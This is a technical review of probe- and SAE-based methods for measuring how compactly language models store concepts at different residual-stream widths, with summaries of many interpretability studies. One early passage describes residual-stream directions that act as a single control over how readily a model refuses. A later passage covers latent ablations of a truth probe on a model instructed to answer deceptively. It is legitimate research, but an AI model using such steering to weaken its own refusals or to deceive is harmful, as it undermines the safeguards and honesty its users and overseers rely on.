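Harmful intent is a fairly typical case. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested 113 yes-or-no concepts on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they trained several kinds of probe on up to 1,024 examples, chose the kind that did best on validation data, and measured it on a test set. A probe on SAE latents won on 14 of the 113 concepts, and including these probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. Probes on SAE latents also gave no consistent advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often generalised worse to altered texts.

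A side result of that study may matter more for comparing widths. On average across the 113 concepts, dictionary size had relatively little effect on the accuracy of probes that used a given number of latents, while a higher L0 improved it. An average can hide splitting in individual concepts, so the tester still needs several dictionary sizes. But a mismatch in L0 could distort the k-sparse curves at least as much as a mismatch in dictionary size.

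Matching the SAEs on reconstruction error doesn't remove the problem. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 Small with the same dictionary size and almost the same L0 and reconstruction error. One SAE in each pair had an extra training term for preserving the predictions of linear probes, which reduced the distortion of those predictions by about 11%. So two SAEs can score almost the same on L0 and reconstruction error and still preserve different concepts. On a Pythia model, the extra term did not improve probes limited to a few latents, which suggests that keeping a concept readable and keeping it in few latents are separate problems.

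SAEs have one advantage here, because people can inspect what the latents respond to. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent responding to question marks was among the best at separating their prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They then corrected the data, so the linear probe's excellent results are partly due to the SAE.

The two methods describe refusal differently. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a different direction in the residual stream for each of eleven categories of refusal. Yet adding any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The directions act like a single control over how readily the model refuses, and differ mainly in the style of refusal they produce. The SAE latents formed a small core common to many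 kinds of refusal and a long tail specific to particular styles and subjects. The core helps explain why the different directions have such similar effects, and the tail helps explain the differences in style. A tester therefore has to define the concept narrowly enough that both methods measure the same thing.

### When a low latent count is misleading

Splitting makes a concept look more spread out than it is, but an SAE can also make one look too compact. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (ICML 2026) presented a simple model of how this happens. In this model, a text that contains reasoning adds to the stream both a fixed cue, such as the direction for the word "wait", and a component that varies from text to text and is spread over m further directions.

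The penalty on total activity shrinks active latents by λ/2. If the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, it also sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, a cue of strength 1 shrinks to 0.8, so the SAE keeps 64% of its squared strength. If a varying part with a total strength of about 1 covers four directions, its components have a typical size of 0.5, and the SAE keeps about half of their squared strength. If it covers 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, and only about 1% of the squared strength survives. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a fixed penalty, the surviving share falls exponentially as m grows.

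The search for latents would then find one excellent latent, the one for the cue, and the tester would record a count of one. An ordinary probe would not correct the mistake, because the varying part averages to zero in this model, so the probe also relies on the cue alone. The difference vectors do include the varying part, so their participation ratio is about 4 when m is 100. This is a good reason to prefer that ratio to a probe's accuracy, and not to treat agreement between a probe and a single latent as proof that the concept is compact.

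The effect could also reverse the result of comparing two widths. If the varying part covered four directions in the narrower model and 100 in the wider one, the SAE would keep about half of it in the narrower model but almost none in the wider one. The wider model could then have the lower latent count even though it uses far more directions.

Ma and colleagues tested real SAEs in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text, then inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into texts without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded to the words alone. For the remaining latents, a language model wrote counterexamples, and none of the latents tracked reasoning reliably under these tests. Researchers can easily run the same check for sentiment by adding words such as "wonderful"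 to neutral texts. If one model's count depends on a latent that responds to the words alone and the other's doesn't, the counts measure different things.

### Curved and dense concepts

Both the nine-latent case and the cue model assume that concepts are made of straight directions. Many concepts with a range of values lie on curves or curved surfaces instead, which researchers call concept manifolds. Days of the week form a loop, for example, and temperatures form a curve from cold to hot. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape:

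- In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents fires for every value, and their activities work like coordinates.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, and different latents fire for different values.
- In dilution, many latents with partly overlapping stretches fire together, and no small group is enough.

A loop of days in two dimensions could therefore give a count of two, seven or more. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, where many of the paper's contributors work, gives a real example from a temperature curve. One latent fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Someone who studied them separately would probably count two concepts.

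Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with expansion factors of 8 and 16 and between 64 and 256 active latents. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The share of variance explained levelled off only well after the latents outnumbered the concept's dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. So the latent count for a curved concept is, on average, higher than its number of dimensions, whatever the model's width.

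The excess may depend on width, though. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised sparse decoder captures a k-dimensional concept compactly if its reconstruction is good enough, the dictionary has k latents that span exactly those dimensions, and every pair of latents in the dictionary has a cosine below 1/(2k − 1). Among 16,384 random directions, the largest cosine is about 0.17 at a width of 1,152 and 0.13 at a width of 2,048, so the guarantee would cover concepts of up to three dimensions in the narrower model and four in the wider one. Trained latents overlap more than random directions, especially after splitting, so the guarantee may fail at both widths. But the calculation suggests that concepts are harder to capture compactly in a narrower stream, which would bias latent counts against the claim that narrow models concentrate concepts.

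L0, the number of active latents, also matters here. In artificial data made of 48 known shapes in 128 coordinates, the SAE was best at capturing shapes compactly when about four latents were active. With fewer, it split the shapes across unrelated latents, and with more, it diluted them.

The design of the SAE also changes the count. According to *Projecting Assumptions*, a latent with a ReLU can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. A TopK SAE needs concepts to differ in angle and works best if they all have the same number of dimensions, because it always activates the same number of latents. This makes it poorly suited to testing whether one model uses more dimensions for a concept than another. TopK is still convenient for matching L0, but the tester should repeat the main comparison with a ReLU-type SAE at the same average L0. If the two SAEs rank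 the widths differently, the SAE design is the more likely cause.

Some information may not suit a sparse dictionary. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a linear channel alongside the SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The channel could pass on 24 directions without any sparsity, and it reduced the number of latents that fire on a large share of tokens by up to 84%. Removing this 24-dimensional component from the stream lowered a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the topics of exam questions from 98.7% to chance. Removing the 2,048 latents most closely aligned with topic barely changed the accuracy. A count of latents would therefore make topic look extremely diffuse, even though 24 directions were enough to carry it.

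Counting groups of latents instead of single latents is a partial remedy. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of finding latents that belong together, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Similarity between the latents' directions did not recover the groups. The best results came from statistics on which latents fire together or exclude each other, such as a model that estimates a separate coupling for every pair. In the review example, these statistics could place the nine latents in one group, since no two of them ever fire on the same review. But they would do the same if the model had nine separate directions, so grouping also needs the test on held-out subjects.

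### Where the methods agree

Probes and SAEs do agree on some properties of concepts. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) looked at where 27 concepts, such as male–female and the past tense of verbs, lie relative to the table that turns the final stream into predictions. The table's vectors, one per token, vary much more along some directions than others. Across 17 models from 896 to 5,120 wide, the concepts tended to avoid the directions with the most variance. Starting from the highest-variance direction, the researchers had to include directions holding 93% of the table's variance to cover half of a concept vector's squared length, compared with 76% for a random vector.

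That result used differences between averages, which could produce the pattern on their own because subtracting two similar words cancels whatever they share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the test with SAE latents and linear probes. On their scale, zero means no preference and negative values mean avoidance. SAE latents scored between −0.19 and −0.28 in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and linear probes scored −0.17 in Llama 3.2 3B and −0.19 in Qwen2.5 3B. In Gemma 2 9B, the probes were at chance for 25 of the 27 concepts, so the agreement is mostly between different models rather than within the same one.

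The result also concerns where a concept lies, not how many directions it uses. All nine latents in the review example could avoid the same high-variance directions as the probe, and the counts would still be nine latents and one probe direction. The result doesn't show that concepts avoid the directions in which the residual stream varies most, because the variance here is that of the output table.

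### Reading the four outcomes

In the table below, a width effect means the narrower model's count is lower by more than the spread between seeds. The probe column is based on the participation ratio of the difference vectors, supported by the curve of probe accuracy against the number of directions. The SAE column is based on the number of latents needed to reach 90% of the probe's advantage.

| Probe | SAE | Likeliest reading | Next check |
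|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The narrower model uses fewer directions because it has merged or dropped parts of the concept | Probe for the parts separately, such as legal citations and formal wording |
| No | Yes | The models store the concept alike, but the SAEs split it more finely in the wider one | Change the dictionary size and L0, and test probes on held-out subjects |
| Yes | No | The narrower model uses fewer directions and the SAEs miss the difference, or noise has inflated the wider model's ratio | Compare the ratio with its measured baseline, then probe the SAE's reconstruction |
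| No | No | Any effect of width is too small for this test to detect | Work out the smallest detectable effect from the seeds, and run both methods on artificial streams with a known difference |

The third row needs care because noise in the difference vectors raises the ratio more in the wider model, which favours the claim. In the last row, with three seeds at each of two widths and the standard deviation of 4 between seeds assumed earlier, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 9 or more. A result of "no effect" would therefore not rule out a change from 12 directions to 9.

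The two methods can also give opposite results, for instance if the narrower model has a lower participation ratio but needs more latents. Dictionaries of equal size could cause this, since they give the narrower model a larger expansion factor and possibly more feature splitting. In that case, the difference vectors are better evidence about the model because they don't depend on a dictionary.

Even a result in the first row can be wrong if both methods fail for the same reason. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model stores concepts in superposition. They trace the SAEs' failure mainly to the dictionary learned in training. A narrower stream probably has more superposition, so these failures could affect the two widths differently. The test set should therefore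 include combinations missing from the training set, such as positive restaurant reviews when all the restaurant reviews in training were negative.

### A causal tie-breaker

When the counts disagree and the checks in the table don't settle the matter, the tester can change the stream and see what happens to the model's answers. Sentiment is a good concept for this because it is harmless, has plenty of labelled data and allows one-word answers. The procedure is the same for every model:

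1. Give the model short reviews and ask whether each is positive or negative. Record the margin, which is the model's score for the word "positive" minus its score for "negative".
2. At one layer, add the probe's direction to the stream at every token and record the change in the margin. Scale the added vector to a fixed length, such as 5% of the stream's root-mean-square distance from its average.
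3. Add up the directions of the top k latents for positive sentiment, scale the sum to the same length, and add that instead. Repeat for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
4. Do the same with at least 100 random directions of that length.
5. Plot the effect of the latents, as a share of the probe's effect, against k.

If the margin responds in proportion to the added vector, the curves for the arrangements in the review example are easy to predict. These figures assume that the probe points in the direction the model uses, that all latents count equally in the sum, and that any further latents have nothing to do with sentiment:

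| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, one latent | 100% | 71% | 50% | 33% |
| One direction, split into nine latents | 71% | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Nine directions, one latent each | 33% | 47% | 67% | 100% |

The second and third rows have the same latent count, but their curves start far apart. A single split latent has most of the probe's effect because it contains the shared direction. In the first row the curve falls because every unrelated latent takes up part of the fixed length. A random direction would typically give about 3% at a width of 1,152 and 2% at 2,048, positive or negative. If the wider model's curve starts near 70% and the narrower one's near 100%, the difference in latent counts comes from splitting. If the wider model's curve starts near 33%, that model does use more directions.

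The order of the latents matters a great deal. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, under an instruction to answer deceptively. They ranked 16,384 latents twice, once by how closely each one's direction matched the probe and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to it. The two top 100s shared only 12 latents. That is well above the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the latents closest to the probe were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

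Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of latents and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 latents that were on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, although it shifted the probe's score far more. Part of this gap is expected, because they had chosen the shared latents for their influence on the answer. The gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked the latents on one half of the statements and removed them on the other.

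Ranking latents by both activity and direction did almost three times as well as ranking them by direction alone (17.6% against 6.1%). For the sentiment test, the tester should therefore use separate reviews to rank latents by their measured effect on the margin. Ranking them by cosine with the probe could make a model look diffuse only because the first latents on the list have little effect.

In the truth experiment, the effect was largest with about 96 shared latents and declined as more were included, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. On 800 statements, 86 answers changed from true to false and 4 from false to true, while accuracy did not improve. The procedure uses the margin because a test that recorded only accuracy could miss a shift like this.

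Removing random sets of latents is a weak baseline. It changed just 1% of answers, but only a small share of latents is active on any one token, and removing an inactive latent has no effect. Scaling every activation change to the same length avoids this problem.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, ran a similar test on sentiment directly, with removal instead of addition. The direction came from about 450 short texts written to evoke eight emotions or a neutral mood. Radwan averaged the stream for each of the nine categories and took the direction along which the averages differed most. Projecting this direction out of the stream at every layer and token had very different effects on the accuracy of three models at classifying film reviews. The widths come from the models' published configurations:

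| | Width | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average drop for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,096 | 88.0% | 82.5% | 0.2 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2,048 | 84.4% | 68.6% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 87.6% | 50.5% | 0.1 points |

The drop differs almost sevenfold between two models of the same width, which shows how much model families can differ. The small drop in Llama has at least two possible explanations. The model may use additional directions for sentiment, or the direction found from the emotion texts may only partly match the one it uses for reviews. Repeating the test with a probe trained on reviews would help decide between them.

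The random directions in this experiment had the same length as the sentiment direction, but removing them did not change the stream by the same amount. As in Henry's removal experiment, projecting out a random direction removes very little of the stream, and even less in a wider model. Radwan also used only three random directions per model, too few to reliably estimate how much their effects vary.

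Changing the stream at every token is important. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), removing one sentiment direction reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews by 76%. Removing the direction only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%, because the model collects a clause's sentiment at the punctuation that follows it. Radwan's three models lost about 15%, 46% and 99% of their above-chance accuracy.

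Adding and removing a direction can also give different results. Radwan could steer Llama and Mistral models by adding the sentiment direction but not Qwen or Gemma models, even though removing it reduced Qwen3 8B's performance to chance. The tester should compare the models using both adding and removing. If the narrower model looks more concentrated only when directions are added, the tie-breaker has not settled the question for that concept.

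## What published measurements say about width

A short search of arXiv and the general web found no study that measures how compactly models encode a concept at several widths and a fixed parameter count, but the search was too brief to rule one out. Two comparisons use suitable tools, but on models of very different sizes. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) used ready-made SAEs for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, paired latents whose activity was correlated, and compared the two sets. The larger model has about four times as many parameters, and the paper examines whether the models learn similar features, not how many latents each needs for one concept. A LessWrong post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, used SAEs on GPT-2 Small (768 wide) and Gemma 2 9B (3,584 wide) with 688 text samples. Here the wider model has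 more than seventy times as many parameters.

Most other published results concern crowding or overall dimensionality, the number of directions along which the stream varies over a whole set of texts. Overall dimensionality can stay nearly the same while a single concept becomes more or less compact. If a set of texts takes up 30 dimensions and "legal text" goes from one direction to two, the total rises to about 31, a change too small for any of the studies below to detect.

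### Overall dimensionality

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* covers 18 open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and residual streams 2,880 to 8,192 wide. It takes the stream at the last token of each prompt and splits it into two regions, a "prediction interface" and a "complement":

1. Find the direction that the output table assigns to the token the model predicts next, and remove it from the stream.
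2. Find the directions along which the prompts now differ most, keep about as many as the participation ratio of those differences, and remove them too.
3. Repeat step 2 on what is left.
4. Everything removed so far is the interface. The rest, which spans thousands of dimensions, is the complement.

The comparison of widths relies mainly on the directions from step 2. These are simply the directions of greatest variance between prompts after step 1 has removed one direction, although the name "interface" suggests that they lie close to the output.

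The study uses two sets of prompts for this comparison. One consists of 14 questions with one-token answers, each in 16 versions that differ in wording, clutter and format. The other consists of 96 story openings in 12 categories. Four model families appear in two sizes each, and their instruction-tuned versions have these participation ratios, averaged over five depths:

| Model | Width | Step 2, questions | Step 2, story openings | Complement, questions |
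|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 2.3 | 17.5 | 48.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 3.2 | 17.4 | 64.7 |
| Gemma 9B | 3,584 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 27B | 4,608 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 33.0 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 40.0 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 10.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 42.5 |

Neither region grows with width. Across all ten instruction-tuned models, the step 2 ratio correlates with width at 0.27 on the questions and −0.29 on the story openings, and neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The complement has more dimensions in the wider models, but the prompts do not vary along more directions there.

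Ten models are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. A power law relating their ratios on the questions to width has an exponent of 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.71. Halving the width could therefore do anything from raising the ratio by 16% to lowering it by 39%. The real uncertainty is larger, because models from the same family are not independent.

The narrow end of the range is especially hard to interpret. The two models with 2,880 coordinates, both GPT-OSS, are mixture-of-experts models, and the study has no dense model narrower than 3,584. GPT-OSS 120B can be so large at that width only because most of its parameters are in 128 parallel experts. The two GPT-OSS models have the lowest ratios of all ten models on the questions, as the claim about narrow streams would predict, but higher ratios than any dense model on the story openings. Excluding them changes the correlation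 on the questions from 0.27 to −0.33.

The mixture-of-experts design may itself raise the ratio. Mistral 7B and its mixture-of-experts relative Mixtral 8×7B are both 4,096 wide, but their ratios on the story openings are 15.5 and 23.4. Post-training also affects the ratio. In eight pairs of models with the same width, the ratio on the questions ranged from 2.9 to 7.2 for the base versions and from 3.6 to 5.0 for the instruction-tuned versions.

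A model with a low ratio may still use many directions. In the study, scrambling the complement at an early layer shifted the next-token predictions by 2.8 nats on average, while rotating the step 2 directions shifted them by about 0.05. The complement has far more dimensions, so the two numbers don't compare the importance of single directions. But they do show that a model depends heavily on parts of the stream that the step 2 ratio leaves out.

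The earlier study *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, 2023) measured intrinsic dimension in three dense models with narrower streams. The models belong to Meta's OPT family and have 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, with widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 respectively. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a point can move while staying within the shape the data form. A loop of weekdays needs two directions in the stream but has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a point can move only forwards or backwards along it.

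For each of about two dozen collections of text, Cheng and colleagues recorded the stream at the last token and estimated the intrinsic dimension from how each point's nearest neighbours were arranged. They then took the highest value over all layers. The range of these values stayed about the same as the width quadrupled, though the values were slightly higher in the larger models. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* cites the stable range as support and, like Cheng and colleagues, describes the values as "of order 10". This is loose, since Cheng and colleagues report only that nearly all the values were below 100.

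According to their published configurations, the two smaller OPT models both have 24 layers. Their widths are 1,024 and 2,048, so the wider model is also larger, and model size is a confound. Cheng and colleagues suggest that larger models find better low-dimensional representations. If so, the effect of size could hide an opposite effect of width.

The estimated intrinsic dimension also depends on the text and the method. Replacing the words with random ones raised it, and shuffling them raised it by less. Cheng and colleagues tried twelve estimators. Three gave no sensible results, and the other nine could give quite different profiles across the layers of the same model. A comparison of widths should therefore use one estimator throughout.

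A residual stream can be severely crowded even when its intrinsic dimension is low, so an intrinsic dimension in the tens does not show that the narrowest OPT model, with 1,024 coordinates, has room to spare. In the toy example from Guo and colleagues, 50 of 10,000 concepts are active at once. Changing the strengths of those 50 moves the stream along only 50 directions, so the intrinsic dimension around any one input is about 50. But other inputs use other concepts, and the network has to fit all 10,000 directions into the same stream.

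### Crowding and the parameter budget

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured crowding more directly. They trained toy networks of the kind that Elhage and colleagues had used, with widths from 8 to 1,024 and 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They varied weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks a network's weights a little at every step. The networks dropped rare features when weight decay was positive, but kept nearly all of them when it was negative, which pushed the length of every feature's vector towards 1.

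The two kinds of network responded differently to a narrower stream:

| | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Positive | Negative |
| Effect of narrowing | The network drops more of the rare features | The network keeps the features, and their directions overlap more |
| Main source of error | Features that are active but have no direction | Interference between directions |
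| Loss | Depends on how common the dropped features are | Roughly proportional to 1/d |

In the strong case, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as 1/d raised to a power, and the power was 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three different distributions of feature frequency. It is close to 1 because the interference error depends on the squared overlap between directions, which has a minimum size. However one arranges n directions of length 1 in d coordinates, the largest overlap is at least

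√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

which is close to 1/√d when n is much larger than d. The squared overlap is then about 1/d. Going from a width of 1,216 to 640 raises it from 0.0008 to 0.0016.

The most common features had longer directions, whose squared overlaps were close to this minimum. Rarer features overlapped more. The number of well-separated features, meaning those close to the minimum, grew roughly as d²/2, where d is the width. If the same rule held at the widths in DepthBench, there would be room for about 740,000 well-separated directions at 1,216 coordinates and 205,000 at 640. But the rule comes from networks with 1,000 features and at most 100 coordinates, so these figures are only a rough guide.

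These experiments support the second step of the intuitive argument, that a narrower stream makes concepts interfere with one another, as long as the network keeps its concepts. They do not support the third step, because each feature had at most one direction at every width, so there was nothing to concentrate. They also show that weight decay can determine whether narrowing makes concepts overlap or makes the network lose them. A tester should therefore use the same weight decay for every shape, or check that the results don't depend on it.

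Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, with its row in the output table as its direction. The average squared overlap between rows again fell roughly as 1/d. They also found that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/d^0.91.

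The overlap result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because random directions follow the same rule as the trained tables. It does show that wide models do not confine their tokens to a few directions. It concerns tokens at the very end of the model, so concepts in the middle layers could behave differently.

Model size confounds the loss result. Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters in the Chinchilla models grew as d to the power 2.52, so a model twice as wide has nearly six times as many parameters. They suggest that the loss may have one part that depends on width and another that depends on depth, but acknowledge that their data do not separate the two. At a fixed parameter count, extra depth may make up for much of the lost width. In DepthBench, the standard model with 32 layers is about a quarter narrower than the one with 16. With an exponent of 0.91, the width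 part of the loss would be about 30% higher in the narrower model, but its total loss was less than 1% higher.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, held the parameter count fixed. They trained 152 combinations of depth and width at twelve model sizes between 300,000 and 50 million parameters. At each size, they adjusted the feed-forward part until the parameter counts matched to within 0.5%. Each attention head had four coordinates, so wider models had more heads. The models read text as single bytes, with a vocabulary of 256, so the embeddings took up few of the parameters, which removes a problem that complicates the comparison in DepthBench. However, the feed-forward ratio and the number of heads still changed with the shape.

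Their main quantity, F, describes how strongly a trained model's output reacts to small changes in its input, and how much the reactions to different inputs overlap. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Then

G = average of JᵀJ over many texts

F = √(sum of the squared entries of G)

In a model with two inputs, if each input moves its own output by one unit, G is (1, 0; 0, 1) and F is about 1.41. If both inputs move the same output by one unit, G is (1, 1; 1, 1) and F is 2. The total sensitivity (the sum of G's diagonal) is 2 in both cases, so the difference in F comes from the overlap alone. But F also depends on the size of the derivatives, and doubling them all multiplies F by four without changing the overlap. Sun and colleagues reduce this effect by scaling the outputs of all models to the same typical size. They also give every model the same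 65,536 input coordinates (256 positions times 256 possible bytes), so F does not grow with width merely because there are more coordinates.

The depth with the lowest validation loss was 6 layers at 300,000 parameters, 20 at 10 million and 40 at 50 million. By the formula 12Ld², these models would be roughly 65, 200 and 320 wide, so the best models became both wider and deeper as the parameter budget grew, with depth growing faster. Sun and colleagues summarise the best depth as about 5.3 · P^0.46 layers, where P is the number of parameters in millions.

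This trend probably depends on how the models were trained. Extended to 400 million parameters, the formula gives more than 80 layers, but the standard design in DepthBench already did worse with 32 layers than with 16. Sun and colleagues present the fit only as a description of the range they tested.

F and the loss had a correlation of at least 0.95 across shapes in each of the five budgets from 10 to 50 million parameters, so the shapes that predicted text best also reacted least to small changes. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. Sun and colleagues interpret the pattern at larger budgets as a difference in how much each shape amplifies errors. They derive such a link mathematically for a simple regression model but have not shown that it is the cause in language models.

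A low F doesn't show that a model stores concepts well. Sun and colleagues write that F is not a count of semantic features. In one of their toy experiments, F fell as the training set grew, and by the end the network did slightly worse than always predicting the average training example. That constant prediction has an F of zero and contains no information about the input.

F is related to crowding because overlapping feature directions raise it in a one-layer toy network. In a deep model, F combines the effects of all layers, so it provides little information about the residual stream at any one layer. Sun and colleagues did not use probes or SAEs to measure individual concepts, but their set of models is close to what the test needs. A tester could train a similar set with very little compute and collect difference vectors from it. However, byte-level models with at most 50 million parameters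 and 256 bytes of context can represent only fairly simple concepts.

### Redesigned residual streams

Two further studies change the residual stream itself. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) examines models with hyper-connections, which use several parallel residual streams, four in this study. The four streams start as identical copies. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of them, writes its output back to each in different amounts, and can also mix the streams with one another. A model that needed more room could spread its concepts over all four.

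The models mostly used one stream. In the main model, that stream supplied most of the layers' input, received most of their output, and grew much larger than the others in the later layers. Mixing between the streams was substantial only near the start. Alimaskina and colleagues trained versions of the model in which five of every six mixing steps passed each stream along unchanged. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium-sized model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one.

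Alimaskina and colleagues trained crosscoders to find which streams held the model's features. A crosscoder works like an SAE but rebuilds all four streams from one shared set of latents, so each latent has a separate vector in every stream. They assigned each latent to the stream in which its vector was longest. In the earliest layers, one stream had most of the latents. From layer 4 onwards, most belonged to the stream that also dominated reading and writing.

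This method may overstate the imbalance, because reconstructing a stream with larger values takes longer directions. Unless the streams are first scaled to the same size, the largest one would be assigned most latents even if all four carried the same features. The reading and writing weights are separate evidence that one stream dominates, but they don't show what share of the features the other three hold.

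The collapse also depends partly on how training starts. When Alimaskina and colleagues made the four copies slightly different at the start, the sizes of the streams became more even and perplexity fell to 25.65 in the medium-sized model and 24.29 in the large one. The extra width was apparently useful, but the original models had not learned to use it.

This result means that the number of coordinates can overstate how much room a model uses, so when comparing widths it would help to report the participation ratio of the whole stream over ordinary text next to the width d. If two models of different widths vary along equally many directions, a difference in concentration is harder to attribute to lack of room. The result is not evidence about concentration itself, because the dominant stream is as wide as an ordinary residual stream and a concept inside it could take up one direction or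 twenty.

The other study, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026), comes closest to showing that scarcity concentrates a feature. It investigated a few coordinates of the residual stream whose values are far larger than the rest, usually at the first token of a text. Researchers disagree about whether models need these outliers. One theory is that they arise because a single stream has to serve as both the model's working memory and the source of its output.

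Vemula therefore split the stream in two. Layers can write to and erase from a scratch stream, while a second stream, called the commitment stream, only accumulates what a gate lets through. By the end of training, the model predicts the next token from the commitment stream alone. A penalty discourages the gate from opening too often, and one version of the model had a penalty six times as strong. These are the results for models with 290 million parameters, all with similar loss:

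| Stream used for the prediction | Persistence | Size of the outlier | Focus on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 0.92 | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Commitment stream, light penalty | 0.58 | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Commitment stream, strong penalty | 0.96 | 6.3 | 4.69 |

Persistence is the share of layers in which the same coordinate is the largest outlier. Size compares the coordinate with the largest average value to the median coordinate. The last column is the outlier's value at the first token divided by its average over all tokens. The commitment stream developed its own outlier. The stronger penalty made this outlier more persistent and more concentrated at the first token, but slightly smaller.

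Vemula's explanation is that a model with fewer chances to write uses them for the most important feature. This resembles the claim about narrow streams, but the penalty limited how often layers could write and left the number of coordinates unchanged. Persistence also does not measure how many directions a feature occupies. A value of 0.96 means that the same coordinate remained the top one in nearly every layer, which can happen whether the feature occupies one coordinate or many.

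The rise from 0.58 to 0.96 is also less striking when compared with the other models. The ordinary residual stream had a persistence of 0.92 without any such penalty, so the strong penalty mainly brought the commitment stream back to about that level. In the ordinary models with 160 million parameters, persistence was only 0.54. Those smaller models also had lower perplexity, about 41 against 56, so the two sizes probably differ in how well they were trained as well as in parameter count. Persistence evidently varies a lot for reasons unrelated to sparsity.

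Being the first token of a text is also an unusual concept, and a model may treat it differently from sentiment or legal language. Many models direct attention to the first token when no other token is relevant, and a large fixed value may help them do so. One could test the claim with this design by narrowing only the commitment stream, keeping the connected scratch stream at a constant width, and counting the directions an ordinary concept takes up in the commitment stream.
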